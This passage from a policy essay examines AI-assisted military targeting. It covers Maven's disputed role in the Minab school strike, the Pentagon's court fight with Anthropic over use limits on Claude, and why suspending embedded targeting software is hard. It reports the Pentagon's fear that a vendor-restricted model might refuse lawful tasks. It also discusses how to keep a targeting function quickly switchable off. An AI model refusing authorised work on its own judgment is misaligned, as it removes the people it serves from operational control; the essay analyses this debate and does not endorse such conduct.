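In the earlier example of 1,000 targets with five outdated entries, suppose the new tool flags four of the five along with 100 correct ones. At 15 minutes each, analysts could check all 104 in only 26 hours of work and remove the four outdated entries. The fifth would still go undetected if staff treated the other 896 targets as cleared.

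The argument for a suspension is that nobody outside the inquiry knows how far the fault extends. Over-reliance on AI reportedly contributed to the strike, and a new AI check could make that over-reliance worse. Pentagon officials also say that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An outdated target that an analyst rejects may therefore reappear unless someone also corrects the record.

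The software's role in the strike remains disputed. The Arms Control Association, describing CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, reports that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Other summaries of Bloomberg's investigation are more cautious. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, Maven could have recommended the site for that person to approve.

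A restriction would have fitted the evidence better than either extreme. CENTCOM could have kept using Maven to combine intelligence and track its own forces, but barred it from ranking or proposing fixed targets until staff had confirmed each one with recent information. This would have slowed the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign had struck 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day.

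The new procedures may achieve much the same if staff refresh every planned target. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because the Pentagon hasn't published error rates from before and after the changes. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly mistake.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems because of a dispute over who may limit its use, not because of a measured error rate.

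In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused.

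The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon holds that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating operations. A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse a lawful task during a battle. Voters can also remove a government but have no say over a company's terms.

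Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions, but argues that the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He also says today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A developer has relevant evidence about reliability, but also a commercial interest in its reputation.

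Two courts have reached different results, under different laws, on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she considered the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose another vendor, but not to punish Anthropic. In Washington, an appeals court upheld a separate designation by 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned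 what Anthropic does, not why.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Anthropic's products across the federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports no decision on the petition as of 14 October.

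Neither of Anthropic's two limits clearly covers decision support. Claude could rank targets in Maven and leave the approval to a person, so it wouldn't be selecting and attacking them by itself. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, the limits wouldn't have required anyone to check the record for the Minab school.

The case also shows that a supplier can do little once a military is running its model. Lin found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. The appeals court pointed out that the company builds restrictions into Claude, but it has to do so before delivery. A supplier that learns of a fault can warn its customer, issue a corrected version or refuse to renew the contract, but it may be unable to switch the model off.

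A programme doesn't necessarily end when a supplier refuses to renew its contract. Defense One (2026) reports that Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, after employees objected to helping the Pentagon, and that Palantir took over the work. A supplier's refusal can delay the use of a system or make it more expensive, but another company may accept the terms. Governments and armed forces, not only suppliers, therefore have to set rules on when to stop a targeting system.

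### What makes withdrawal hard

The order to remove Claude came a week into a war in which the military was using it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing The Washington Post, reported in March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran. The 180 days allowed for the removal ended on 2 September, but the appeals ruling three weeks later described the removal as still in progress. The lawsuits may have slowed it.

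A force can't wait that long when a system is making dangerous mistakes. In the earlier example of a detector whose error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the fault adds 40 wrong nominations a week, or more than 1,000 over 180 days. Staff need to be able to switch off one function within minutes, even if removing the software takes months. This is easier if engineers keep the parts separate, so that turning off a language model's target rankings doesn't also remove the map of friendly troops' positions.

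Maven would be hard to withdraw because it is so widely used. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it. In a Democracy Now! interview, Manson put the number of accounts at more than 25,000. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The gap between these figures is a reason to distrust the extrapolation, but even 25,000 people would need other tools or procedures if Maven stopped.

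Money also makes withdrawal harder. Military Times puts Palantir's contract for Maven at $1.3 billion, and in March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make the platform a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Once planners budget for software to do the work, a commander who suspends it may have no money to hire analysts. But a regular budget line can also give legislators something specific to question or cut. Contracts could make withdrawal easier by guaranteeing access to logs and requiring the supplier to help move data to a replacement.

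Skills are harder to restore than funding. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* claims that the system delivers targeting information in under a minute, down from 12 hours. A unit used to that speed may no longer have the people or the practice to do the work by hand. Shanahan found targeting staff scarce in 2017, before Maven spread, so withdrawing the software wouldn't end the shortage. The force has to train specialists while the system is still running.

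A commander who stops a system during a war also gives up speed while the enemy keeps fighting, and may worry that the enemy will notice. In air defence, this can be a decisive reason to keep the system running, as it was for Patriot.

Losing speed is a weaker reason to keep using a system that mainly produces more targets to bomb. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran hasn't borne out that theory. Nearly nine months into the war, after many thousands of strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better, but a commander who refuses to suspend a targeting system to avoid losing speed should have to explain what the extra strikes are achieving.
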